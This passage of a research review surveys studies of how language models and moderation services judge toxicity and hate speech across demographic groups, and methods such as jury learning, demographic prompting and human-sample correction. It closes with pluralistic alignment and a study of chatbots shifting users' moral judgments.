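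Sap and colleagues infer from a correlation that the service seems to underestimate how toxic anti-Black posts are. But the correlation shows only whose ranking of the posts the service's scores resemble. It would be the same if every score were 0.2 higher, so it can't show that the scores are too low.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) directly measured how much language models' ratings differ from those of people with different backgrounds. They had GPT-4o and a Claude model rate the offensiveness of 1,500 texts and the politeness of 3,717, without asking the models to represent any particular group. For each text, they calculated how far the model's rating was from each of three people's ratings on a five-point scale, then estimated how that distance varied with the person's background.

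GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points farther from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points farther. The differences for politeness ratings were 0.14 and 0.15 points, respectively. Gender and occupation made no significant difference.

The models' offensiveness ratings were also farther from those of older annotators, by about 0.01 points per year of age. Over 40 years, that is roughly 0.4 points, more than the difference by race. The models' politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points farther from those of people who hadn't finished high school, but this result is weak because such people supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings.

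Schäfer and colleagues stress that the effects are small and that demographic traits explain little of the distance between models and people. They found no clear default persona. Even the racial difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models judge texts as white people do. If one group's ratings vary more or are more often extreme, any single rating will tend to be farther from them, even one by a member of that group. Comparing the distances between models and human annotators with the distances among the annotators themselves would help separate these explanations.

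A model's default label is also different from its estimate of what a named group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates and found that a single model answer predicted a group's average toxicity judgment about as well as labels from three to five of the group's members did.

A speaker's apparent identity can also affect a model's judgment. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity changed models' hate-speech labels, at rates that varied between ethnicities, and that larger models were more stable. In an earlier version (2024), they tested four models by adding either explicit statements of the speaker's ethnicity or implicit markers of it. A changed label isn't always a mistake, since a reclaimed slur can mean something different depending on who uses it. But the label should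 stay the same if the content is equally hateful whoever says it.

### When moderation systems disagree

The choice of system can matter as much as the choice of annotators. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems. They built the hateful sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to act against the group. They used the same phrases for every group, so they could compare how the systems scored the same attack on different groups.

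Average scores for the hateful sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.51 for the Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems also differed in how they treated particular groups:

| System | Average score for attacks on "woke people" | Average score for attacks on Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
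| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians almost twice as high as attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's scored both near the maximum. This difference may reflect policy, since rules against hate speech commonly protect religion and many don't protect political views. A system that applies such a rule correctly should score attacks on the two groups differently, even though someone who cares only about the hostility of the words would call that inconsistent.

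The same caution applies to the averages for whole categories. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.82, race 0.79, gender 0.77, religion 0.74 and disability 0.72, compared with 0.58 for social class, 0.56 for education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. These are scores, not error rates. The categories also contain different mixtures of neutral names and slurs, and slurs tend to raise the scores.

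Scores from different systems don't mean the same thing either. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds about 0.63, while OpenAI's threshold is about 0.40. At a score of 0.5, OpenAI's service would therefore flag a sentence and Mistral's would not. The general-purpose models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for instance, flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, regardless of the score they gave it.

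Some of the largest disagreements were over sentences that praised a group but used a slur for it. For slurs against Black people, these sentences received average scores between 0.86 and 1.00 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but between 0.02 and 0.14 from OpenAI's moderation service. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems' average scores were below 0.02. Mistral's service and the Perspective API averaged about 0.1, partly because they gave high scores to praise of groups such as white nationalists. Whether such praise should count as hate speech again depends on the rule.

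Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see each model's own concept of it. Their results therefore probably overstate how much the models would disagree if a platform gave them all the same detailed policy. The models are also from 2024, and the study's template sentences are cruder than most real posts.

The experiment had no human ratings, so it can't show which group's judgment any system follows. The researchers are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work.

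*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human labels on 46,781 texts from twelve datasets. The models had to identify which traits a text attacked, such as race, religion or disability. Their performance varied between traits and was weaker on texts that attacked several at once. Such gaps can arise because the training data contain fewer examples of attacks on some groups, even without any hostility toward those groups in the data.

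### Errors on real posts and who bears them

Hate speech is rare on a real platform, which makes automatic removal much harder than tests on selected examples suggest. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all public tweets posted on September 21, 2022. Three trained native speakers labeled each tweet according to Twitter's own policy. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

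Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than comparable ordinary ones, while for scams the difference was 29 points. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether AI could have done better. No system they tried, including GPT-5.1, could find most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The systems were better at ranking tweets. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best conventional classifiers scored highest. At that rate, the top 3,200 of 100,000 tweets would contain about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. Automatically removing all 3,200 would delete about 21 other tweets for every hateful one and still miss half of the hateful tweets.

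Many of the false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to discuss it. The classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages, so their speakers would face more errors. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, but even the trained annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful, so some of what counts as model error here is disagreement that also exists between people.

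Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI to choose which tweets people review. They estimate that this could prevent 80% of users' engagement with English-language hate at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. Human review would reduce the harm from crude classifiers, but decisions would again depend on who the reviewers are and which rule they apply.

Missed hate speech and wrongful removals both do harm. Researchers have linked exposure to online hate to worse mental health and to violence, such as attacks on refugees in Germany. Wrongful removal silences people who have broken no rule, and those who write in a stigmatized dialect are at particular risk. The same group can suffer from both errors. If a system misses subtle prejudice against Black people and also mistakes African American English for abuse, lowering its removal threshold will catch more of the prejudice but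 remove more harmless posts by Black users. Raising the threshold will do the reverse, so fixing both errors requires better labels or a better model.

It is harder to tell how many of these decisions large language models already make. OpenAI and Mistral offer moderation services, and Anthropic publishes guidance on moderating content with Claude, so developers expect this use. Tonneau and colleagues report that platforms have cut back human review in favor of AI, but "AI" also includes older classifiers such as the ones they tested.

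### Tone and moderation errors

The study by He and colleagues measured the tone of models' tweets, and the studies by Schäfer, Fasching, Tonneau and their colleagues measured moderation decisions. None of them measured both, so it is an inference that a model with a liberal or conservative tone will make moderation errors that lean the same way.

A model that learned from one group's text might plausibly pick up both how that group writes and what it finds offensive, since people's moral concerns are related to both. But a developer can train a model to write calmly without changing which posts it would flag, and a model that seldom expresses anger may still recognize it well. Jung and colleagues also found that models' scores on tests of sexism and racism didn't predict their behavior in practical tasks, which is another reason to doubt that how a model writes predicts what it would flag.

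The closest evidence concerns annotators' values. Davani and colleagues compared the Perspective API with each of their participants and found that its agreement with a participant rose by 0.027 for each additional point the participant scored on care. The effect is small and may not mean that the API's scores reflect a concern for care. People who scored high on care called more comments offensive, and the API tended to give high toxicity scores, so the two would agree more often anyway. The API also doesn't write text, so it has no tone to compare.

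To test directly whether a model's tone affects its moderation decisions, researchers could measure how closely each model's tweets about masks match the tone of liberals' and conservatives' tweets, then have the same models moderate comments about masks that people from both groups had already labeled. If tone matters, the models that sound more like conservatives should also make decisions closer to conservatives' labels. The researchers would also need to measure the models' opinions about masks, because those opinions could influence both tone and decisions.

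## Predicting the judgments of groups that disagree

When annotators disagree about a post, a majority vote keeps one answer and discards the others, along with any record of who gave them. Majority labels also make classifiers look better than they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.73 when the labels of annotators outside the majority also count. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

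Researchers have tried several replacements for the majority label. A model can predict each annotator's label separately, a developer can choose whose predicted votes count, or a language model can answer on behalf of a demographic group. Researchers can also use a small sample of human labels to correct a model's labels. Most of these methods are limited because people of the same age, gender or race disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with everyone else.

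### A separate prediction for each annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran introduced a design in 2022 in which one language model converts the text into a representation and passes it to many small output layers, one per annotator. Each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. The system predicts how each annotator would label a new comment, so the developer can see the predicted disagreement among them.

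Groups differ on average in what they find toxic, so demographic information should improve such predictions. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added a layer for each group, so all the women in the data shared one layer and all the men another. They trained the system on labels from 5,002 Americans and compared it with the original design. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random.

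For women, the F1 score (out of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the shuffled ones. For men, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Grouping by age, education or sexual orientation had no significant benefit either. The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each member. For example, white annotators may label African American English as toxic more often than others do, but a particular white annotator may never do it.

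Demographic information was unlikely to help much in this test, because each annotator had labeled about 22 comments. Knowing that someone is a woman adds little once a model has examples of her labels. It should help most for people whose labels the model doesn't have. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested that case.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ratings by 2,614 people, covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the rater, or both. When raters from the training data judged new texts, the demographic profile improved the predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID made no real difference. For new raters, neither improved on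 predictions from the text alone. The profile could have helped there, because the model could apply what it had learned about other people with similar demographics, whereas it had learned nothing about the new ID numbers.

The profile helped mainly with raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her just as an ID number would. The model can then learn her rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

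### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning method also predicts individual annotators' ratings, but it lets the developer choose whose predicted ratings count. The developer might specify a jury of six men and six women, divided evenly among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American jurors. The system draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this many times and reports the median of the averages, so that one unusual draw doesn't decide the outcome. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

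Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Compared with the makeup of a large toxicity dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, while a standard classifier, which gives everyone the same answer, had an average error of 1.05. Some of the changed classifications may therefore come from the more accurate model rather than the moderators' choice of jurors.

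The choice of jurors can still determine the outcome. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B find a certain kind of post hateful. On average, a jury with six members from each group will split evenly. With seven from A and five from B, the expected share who find the post hateful is (7 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2)/12, or 55%. With five from A and seven from B, it is 45%. If the system removes whatever more than half the jury finds hateful, changing one seat can change whether the post is removed. Jury learning requires someone to choose the jury's makeup openly, but it doesn't make that choice neutral.

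The jurors are also only as varied as the people in the dataset. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used a part of this dataset in which 23 of the 5,002 annotators were non-binary. A jury with several non-binary seats would repeatedly use simulations of the same few people.

### Demographic prompting

In demographic prompting, the researcher gives a language model a rater's age, gender or other traits and asks how such a person would rate a text. This doesn't require anyone's past labels. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness. According to the summary in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), the models' ratings were closest to those of white annotators, and naming a rater's traits rarely improved the match.

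Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked whether the choice and number of traits matter. They used five datasets that record five to nine traits for each person, and tried every combination of traits on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For most tasks, they used weighted Cohen's kappa to measure agreement. It corrects for chance, as Fleiss' kappa does, and gives partial credit for near misses.

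Adding the rater's traits to the prompt helped most with toxicity ratings. Mistral's agreement with people rose from 0.276 without any traits to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models did best with one to three traits, and the prompt with all eight was never the best. On politeness, adding traits mostly lowered agreement. Adding race reduced Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101. When the models named the emotion in ISEAR descriptions, giving the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, but every combination of traits made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate.

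The researchers conclude that agreement peaks with one to three traits in the prompt and then falls, though there are exceptions. DeepSeek, for example, did best on sentiment with five. The peak may also be partly due to selection. With eight traits, there are 56 possible three-trait prompts but only one prompt with all eight, and the best of 56 noisy scores will usually beat a single score. Selection can't fully explain the peak, because there are even more four-trait prompts (70) and none of them performed best on toxicity.

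It is hard to predict which traits will help. The traits that most influenced people's ratings didn't reliably improve the models' agreement. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that a trait was more promising if its subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, reacted to the same words in similar ways. That is odd if the prompts work by capturing differences between groups, and suggests some of the gains have another cause.

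### Changing only the rater's identity

Two studies of hate speech changed the identity in the prompt and kept the text the same, but they differ on whether it is a good sign when the model's label changes.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, hoped that it was. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups while playing a member of the targeted group or of a majority group. For statements about Muslims, for instance, the model answered as a Muslim and as a Catholic. The table gives the F1 scores against human labels.

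| Group targeted | Persona from that group | Majority persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Mexicans | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| Muslims | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
| Jews | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| Women | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

In the results of Gajewska and colleagues, the prompt without a persona always did better than both the persona from the targeted group and the majority persona, although they write that it typically fell between the two. They emphasize that the persona from the targeted group always did better than the majority persona. The personas mainly made Gemini miss more hate speech. Of the hateful statements about women, it missed 46% with no persona, 60% when prompted as a woman and 69% when prompted as a man.

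More detailed personas, which the system built from Wikipedia articles related to each statement, worked better. With these, the persona from the targeted group beat the plain prompt for four of the six groups. However, a white persona did better than a Black one on statements about Black people, and better than a Mexican one on statements about Mexicans, so the background information may have helped more than the identity. The correct labels came from crowd workers in general, so the study can't show whether a Muslim persona labels statements as Muslims do.

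In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) instead treat any change in a model's labels between assigned identities as bias. They had 17 mostly older models label 5,000 Bangla comments while posing as annotators with opposite identities, such as "Female" and "Not Female". The share of labels that changed ranged from 0.86%, for Qwen 2.5 7B on that pair, to 31.45%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on "Journalist" and "Not Journalist".

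A third of labels is far too many for a difference in profession to explain. But some of the changes may have nothing to do with identity. The models chose among six overlapping labels, including "Offensive" and "Harmful", and the smallest models became more accurate when the researchers removed some of them. A model that finds two labels about equally likely may switch after any small change to the prompt. Repeating each prompt unchanged would show how often the label switches even when the identity stays the same.

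Whether a change in a label counts as an error depends on the purpose, as it does when human annotators disagree. If the purpose is to simulate different raters, labels should change about as often as they do between real raters with those identities, and in the same direction. Neither study made that comparison.

### When demographic data help

Cai and Zafarani argue that earlier results conflict because the data and models differed. To test this, they randomly split a large hate-speech dataset into training and test sets 1,400 times. For each split, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text and the annotators' traits, then compared the two on annotators who were not in the training set.

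Traits helped most when annotators had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. When the labels were "hateful", "unclear" and "not hateful", the gain in AUC from using traits correlated at −0.32 with disagreement in the training data and at 0.26 with disagreement in the test data. It also helped to have more training data and to test on annotators whose combinations of traits had appeared in training. Cai and Zafarani reason that consistent labels make it easier to learn how a group reacts, while traits can help explain why annotators label contested comments differently.

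These conditions are hard to meet in practice. A moderation team can't choose what its users write, and a subject that produces contested comments after a system launches will usually have produced them in the training data too.

How a model uses the traits also matters. In five of six tests, adding them to the prompt of a model without further training lowered its AUC. Cai and Zafarani's own system first predicts from the text, then uses the traits to adjust that prediction, mainly when it is uncertain. Its better version gained 0.32 points out of 100 over text alone on the large dataset and 4.16 on a smaller set of Reddit comments. In another of their experiments, under favorable conditions, real traits raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled traits lowered it slightly to 64.5, so at least in that experiment the gain came from the traits themselves.

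### How individual differences hide group differences

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a different explanation for the mixed results. They divide an annotator's label into three parts:

$$y=c(x)+\delta(x,z)+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator calls text $x$ offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline $c(x)$ is the share of people in general who find the text offensive. The group shift $\delta(x,z)$ is how much that share differs among people with the annotator's traits $z$. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is particular to the annotator and averages zero within the group.

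Suppose that 20% of people find a post offensive, but 30% of a certain group do. The baseline is 0.2 and the group shift is 0.1. A member's label is 1 with probability 0.3, which makes the remainder 0.7, and otherwise 0, which makes it −0.3. The variance of the remainder is

$$0.3\times 0.7^2+0.7\times(-0.3)^2=0.21$$

A model that accounts for the baseline but not the shift predicts 0.2 for every member. Its expected squared error is 0.22, of which 0.21 comes from the remainder and 0.01 (0.1²) from the missing shift. A model that also accounts for the shift predicts 0.3 and has an expected squared error of 0.21. Accounting exactly for the group's shift therefore reduces the error by less than 5%, which an experiment could easily fail to detect.

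Now suppose that the task is to predict the average label of 30 members. If their remainders are independent, the variance of the average is 0.21/30, or 0.007. The missing shift still costs 0.01, because everyone in the group shares it. The error is 0.017 without the shift and 0.007 with it, a reduction of almost 60%. In general, for the average of $n$ people,

$$\text{expected squared error}=(\text{error about the group's true average})^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

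where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the remainder. Averaging doesn't make the traits more informative. It removes the noise that hid what they contributed.

Real differences between groups seem to be small. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labeled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

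The researchers then gave nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, either the text alone or the text with the annotator's traits. In a third version, the models also had to reason about how people with those traits would read the text. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive texts and its accuracy on inoffensive texts, so guessing scores 0.5.

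| | Text only | With traits | With traits and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, individuals | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
| Balanced accuracy, groups | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.639 |
| Balanced accuracy, population | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 |
| Squared error, group averages | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Squared error, population averages | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The gains are negligible for individuals but clear for groups and the population, at least in squared error. Four smaller models that the researchers trained for the task showed a similar pattern, although traits slightly lowered their accuracy on individuals.

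The arithmetic explains the group results better than the population results. Over the whole population, some groups' positive shifts cancel out other groups' negative ones, so knowing the shifts shouldn't help predict the overall judgment. Wang and colleagues suggest that mentioning traits leads a model to take disagreement into account. Given the text alone, models estimated that 37.1% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people, when only 16.8% did. With traits and reasoning, the models' estimate fell to 25.6% of the texts.

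The gain may also have a more mechanical cause. A model that sees only the text gives the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average for a post is always 0 or 1. Suppose that 30 of 100 people find a post offensive. If the text-only model predicts "no" for all 100, its average of 0 is off by 0.3. A model that predicts "yes" for 20 profiles picked at random has an average of 0.2 and is off by only 0.1, even though it uses no information about any group. Testing with shuffled profiles, the control that Orlikowski and Cai used, would show how much of the gain arises this way.

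This objection doesn't explain all of the improvement. The models also estimated the baseline directly, as a number between 0 and 1, and the average error of single estimates fell modestly, from 0.195 to 0.183, with traits and reasoning.

The evidence that models know the group shifts is weaker. With reasoning, they could tell to some extent which groups are generally quicker to take offense. But the prompted models did less than 4 percentage points better than chance at predicting how a group's reaction to a particular text would differ from its usual tendency. When the researchers replaced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's estimated shifts with shifts from randomly chosen texts, its F1 score on individuals rose from 0.458 to 0.500. In one case, a trained model reasoned sensibly that a Canadian might mind a post attacking Canadians, but it also relied on the stereotype that women are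 more sensitive.

### When a model estimates a group better than people do

Amin and colleagues compared how well language models and people predict a group's judgments. They used 120 comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people. They then asked other people and several language models what percentage of each group would call each comment toxic. A single answer from any of three GPT models was closer to the actual percentage than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage.

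The finding that one model answer is worth about three to five members' own labels follows from the same arithmetic. In the invented example, one member's label is right on average but has an expected squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of the group's view. A model that is always wrong by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04. Averaging five labels does about as well, since 0.21/5 is 0.042. Averaging 30 labels reduces the error to 0.007, while asking the same model 30 times leaves its error at 0.04.

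The model's advantage therefore depends on its bias being small, but the bias grows for rare or narrowly defined groups. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, a model's errors increased as the researchers added traits to the description of a group, and were generally larger for less common racial groups. People also predicted the difference between men's and non-binary people's judgments of the same comment better than most of the models did. This limitation is serious because moderators need a separate estimate for a group mainly when its members' judgments differ from other people's.

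Amin and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning mode often made its estimates worse. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning helped, but they told models to consider how a particular audience would read the text. In Amin and colleagues' experiment, the models reasoned freely and tended to shift from estimating what people would say to deciding whether a comment met a definition of toxicity.

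### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A researcher can measure a model's unknown bias and correct for it. Suppose a model predicts how offensive people over 50 would find 1,000 comments, and its ratings average 2.4. The researcher has people over 50 rate a random sample of the comments and finds that their ratings average 0.6 lower than the model's ratings of the same comments. The corrected estimate is 1.8. This method works even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model makes the correction less precise.

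*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) applied this correction separately to each demographic group. Each task had 1,000 human ratings, of which the method used 200. On offensiveness, GPT-5.2's uncorrected estimates for three age groups were off by an average of 20.1 percentage points, and telling it the rater's traits only reduced the error to 19.7. Correcting the estimates with a random sample of human ratings reduced it to 3.9. The corrected confidence intervals contained the right answer 95% of the time, compared with 12% for the uncorrected ones.

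The correction helped much less on politeness, where GPT-5.2 was already fairly accurate. It lowered the average error from 7.5 to 6.4 points, but raised the error for people over 50 from 11.5 to 13.6, probably because only about nine of the 200 human ratings came from that age group.

To address this problem, Mehrotra and colleagues' main proposal is a system that learns which groups the model misjudges most as the human ratings come in, and collects more ratings from those groups. This lowered the error for people over 50 to 11.2 points on politeness and from 5.6 to 5.2 on offensiveness. It also raised the average error across age groups on both tasks, so it makes sense only for someone who cares most about the worst-served group. The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, using the 200 human ratings without the model, so readers can't tell how much GPT-5.2 contributed.

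A corrected average describes a group's view of a whole collection of texts. It could show that a moderation system is stricter than older users would like, but not whether a particular post should stay up.

### Moral values in place of demographics

Demographic traits may be the wrong way to describe a rater. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues listed moral values and attitudes among the factors their demographic groups left out. Annotators' beliefs also predict some of their labels better than their race does.

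Some researchers have begun to group raters by moral values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "canceling", gave its annotators a moral foundations questionnaire and found no significant relationship between their moral profiles and their gender, age or role in the debate. The researchers therefore grouped the annotators by their questionnaire answers. In the international data of Davani and colleagues, moral profiles varied by region. People who endorsed all the foundations most strongly came mainly from South Asian, African and Arab countries, and those who endorsed them least mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia. But people with similar profiles didn't reliably give similar labels.

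These groupings describe raters but don't show that a model predicts their labels better when it knows their values. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, includes its annotators' MFQ-2 scores and political ideology but leaves the effect of these on the labels to future work. The closest result comes from a small experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) describe. With only 600 training examples, attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics for a fine-tuned model. Such attitudes are narrower than moral foundations. Someone's view of free speech, for instance, bears more directly on a hate-speech label than their general respect for authority.

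A person could label a few dozen comments in the time it takes to complete the MFQ-2, and those labels might well predict the person's other judgments better than their moral values would. In *Beyond Demographics*, the best predictor was an ID number tied to the rater's past labels. A questionnaire would be most useful for people who have labeled nothing, and demographic profiles also failed for these people.

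## Whether a model should match a group's emotions and morals

He and colleagues say that whether a model should match each group's tone, or match all groups equally well, depends on what people use it for. They don't argue that developers should close the gap they measured. Kirgis leaves the same question open for moral concerns. Those who take a side disagree partly because "representing" a group can mean several things.

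### Three ways to represent people who disagree

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, which they call Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. It can faithfully adopt whatever perspective a user requests (steerable pluralism). Or it can give each answer as often as people in a chosen population do (distributional pluralism).

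Suppose a nurse tells a newspaper about dangerous conditions at her hospital, and a user asks whether she was wrong to do so. In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people say she was right to protect patients, 30% say she betrayed her colleagues, and 10% say she should have gone to her superiors first.

| Aim | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Present the range of reasonable views | One answer explaining all three views |
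| Adopt a requested view | If the user asks for the view of someone who puts loyalty first, an argument that she betrayed her colleagues |
| Match the population | One view per conversation: out of 100 conversations, about 60 defend her, 30 accuse her of betrayal and 10 say she should have gone to her superiors |

Sorensen and colleagues define these aims for answers, but the aims also apply to tone. If the people who feel betrayed mostly write angrily, a model that matches the population must sometimes write angrily too. A model that presents the range of views can explain their anger without sounding angry. It could therefore score poorly on affective alignment even if everyone agreed that it had described them fairly. The default scores from He and colleagues count as a failure only if the aim is to match a population.

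All three aims have drawbacks. Presenting the range of reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a bad decision creates false balance. A model asked for a particular view can produce a stereotype. Matching a population means repeating harmful opinions as often as its members hold them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that each aim needs its own evidence.

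Instruction tuning tends to work against the third aim. Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the answers of base and tuned models with people's survey answers. Tuning increased the distance between Gemma 7B, a Google model, and Americans from 0.36 to 0.52, and it also moved nearly all the other models they tested further from people's answers.

### Equal treatment

One position is that a widely used system shouldn't appeal to only one set of moral values. If a chatbot's answers often appeal to care and fairness but seldom mention loyalty or purity, it serves people who value loyalty and purity less well. The best support for this position comes from Stray (2025), *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, which argues that each side deserves fairness because the people who hold the views have equal dignity, even if the views aren't equally good.

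But a model can treat groups equally without matching them. The cheerful model in the earlier worked example treated both groups almost equally by sounding like neither. Similarly, much of what He and colleagues found was distance from both parties. The complaint about inequality doesn't apply to that distance, but it does apply to the models' lean toward liberals on COVID-19.

Matching both groups on average wouldn't resolve the question either. In the same example, a model that drew half its tweets from each group's mix of emotions would score about 0.95 with both, above the partisan baseline of 0.89. But a user who asked for one tweet might still get one that sounded like the other side.

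Stray proposes "maximum equal approval" instead of matching. Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choose the answer with the highest approval rate that both sides share. If 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approved of one answer, 55% of each approved of a second, and 20% of each approved of a third, researchers would choose the second. In a bitter dispute, even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see balanced coverage as hostile. Someone also has to decide which positions are significant enough to count as sides.

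### Whether a model's morals rub off on its users

The complaint about a single moral register is more serious if that register influences people. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested for this influence in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, using two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from duties, such as never intentionally harming an innocent person, and the other argued from consequences.

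In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone once more. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater good, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either view. If $r_1$ is the share of harmful acts that a person rejects in the first ten and $r_2$ the share in the other ten, the standard formulas for the two inclinations are

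$$U=r_2-r_1,\qquad D=\frac{r_1}{1-U}$$

where $U$ is the inclination to judge by consequences and $D$ the inclination to judge by duties. Someone who rejects five of the first ten acts and nine of the others has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of about 0.83.

Each chatbot moved people toward its own principle. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the duty-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on $D$ than the other group, and those who had talked to the consequence-based one scored 0.98 higher on $U$. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

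These are large effects for a single session, but the follow-up test used the same 20 dilemmas people had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers without changing their general outlook. The chatbots also argued for one principle throughout, which ordinary assistants may not do. The experiment didn't vary emotional tone.

The second experiment included a control group that talked to no chatbot, and tested whether the chatbots' influence extended to other topics. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination to judge by duties, and this was linked to less willingness to vote for all 11 policies. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such people see approving a new policy as riskier than keeping things as they are. The consequence-based chatbot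 had no significant effect of this kind.

The policy results are indirect effects. The researchers estimated how much the chatbot changed the moral inclination and how strongly that inclination was correlated with policy views, then combined the two estimates. Such an effect can appear even when overall support for a policy hasn't changed, and people's moral inclinations and policy views may share other causes.

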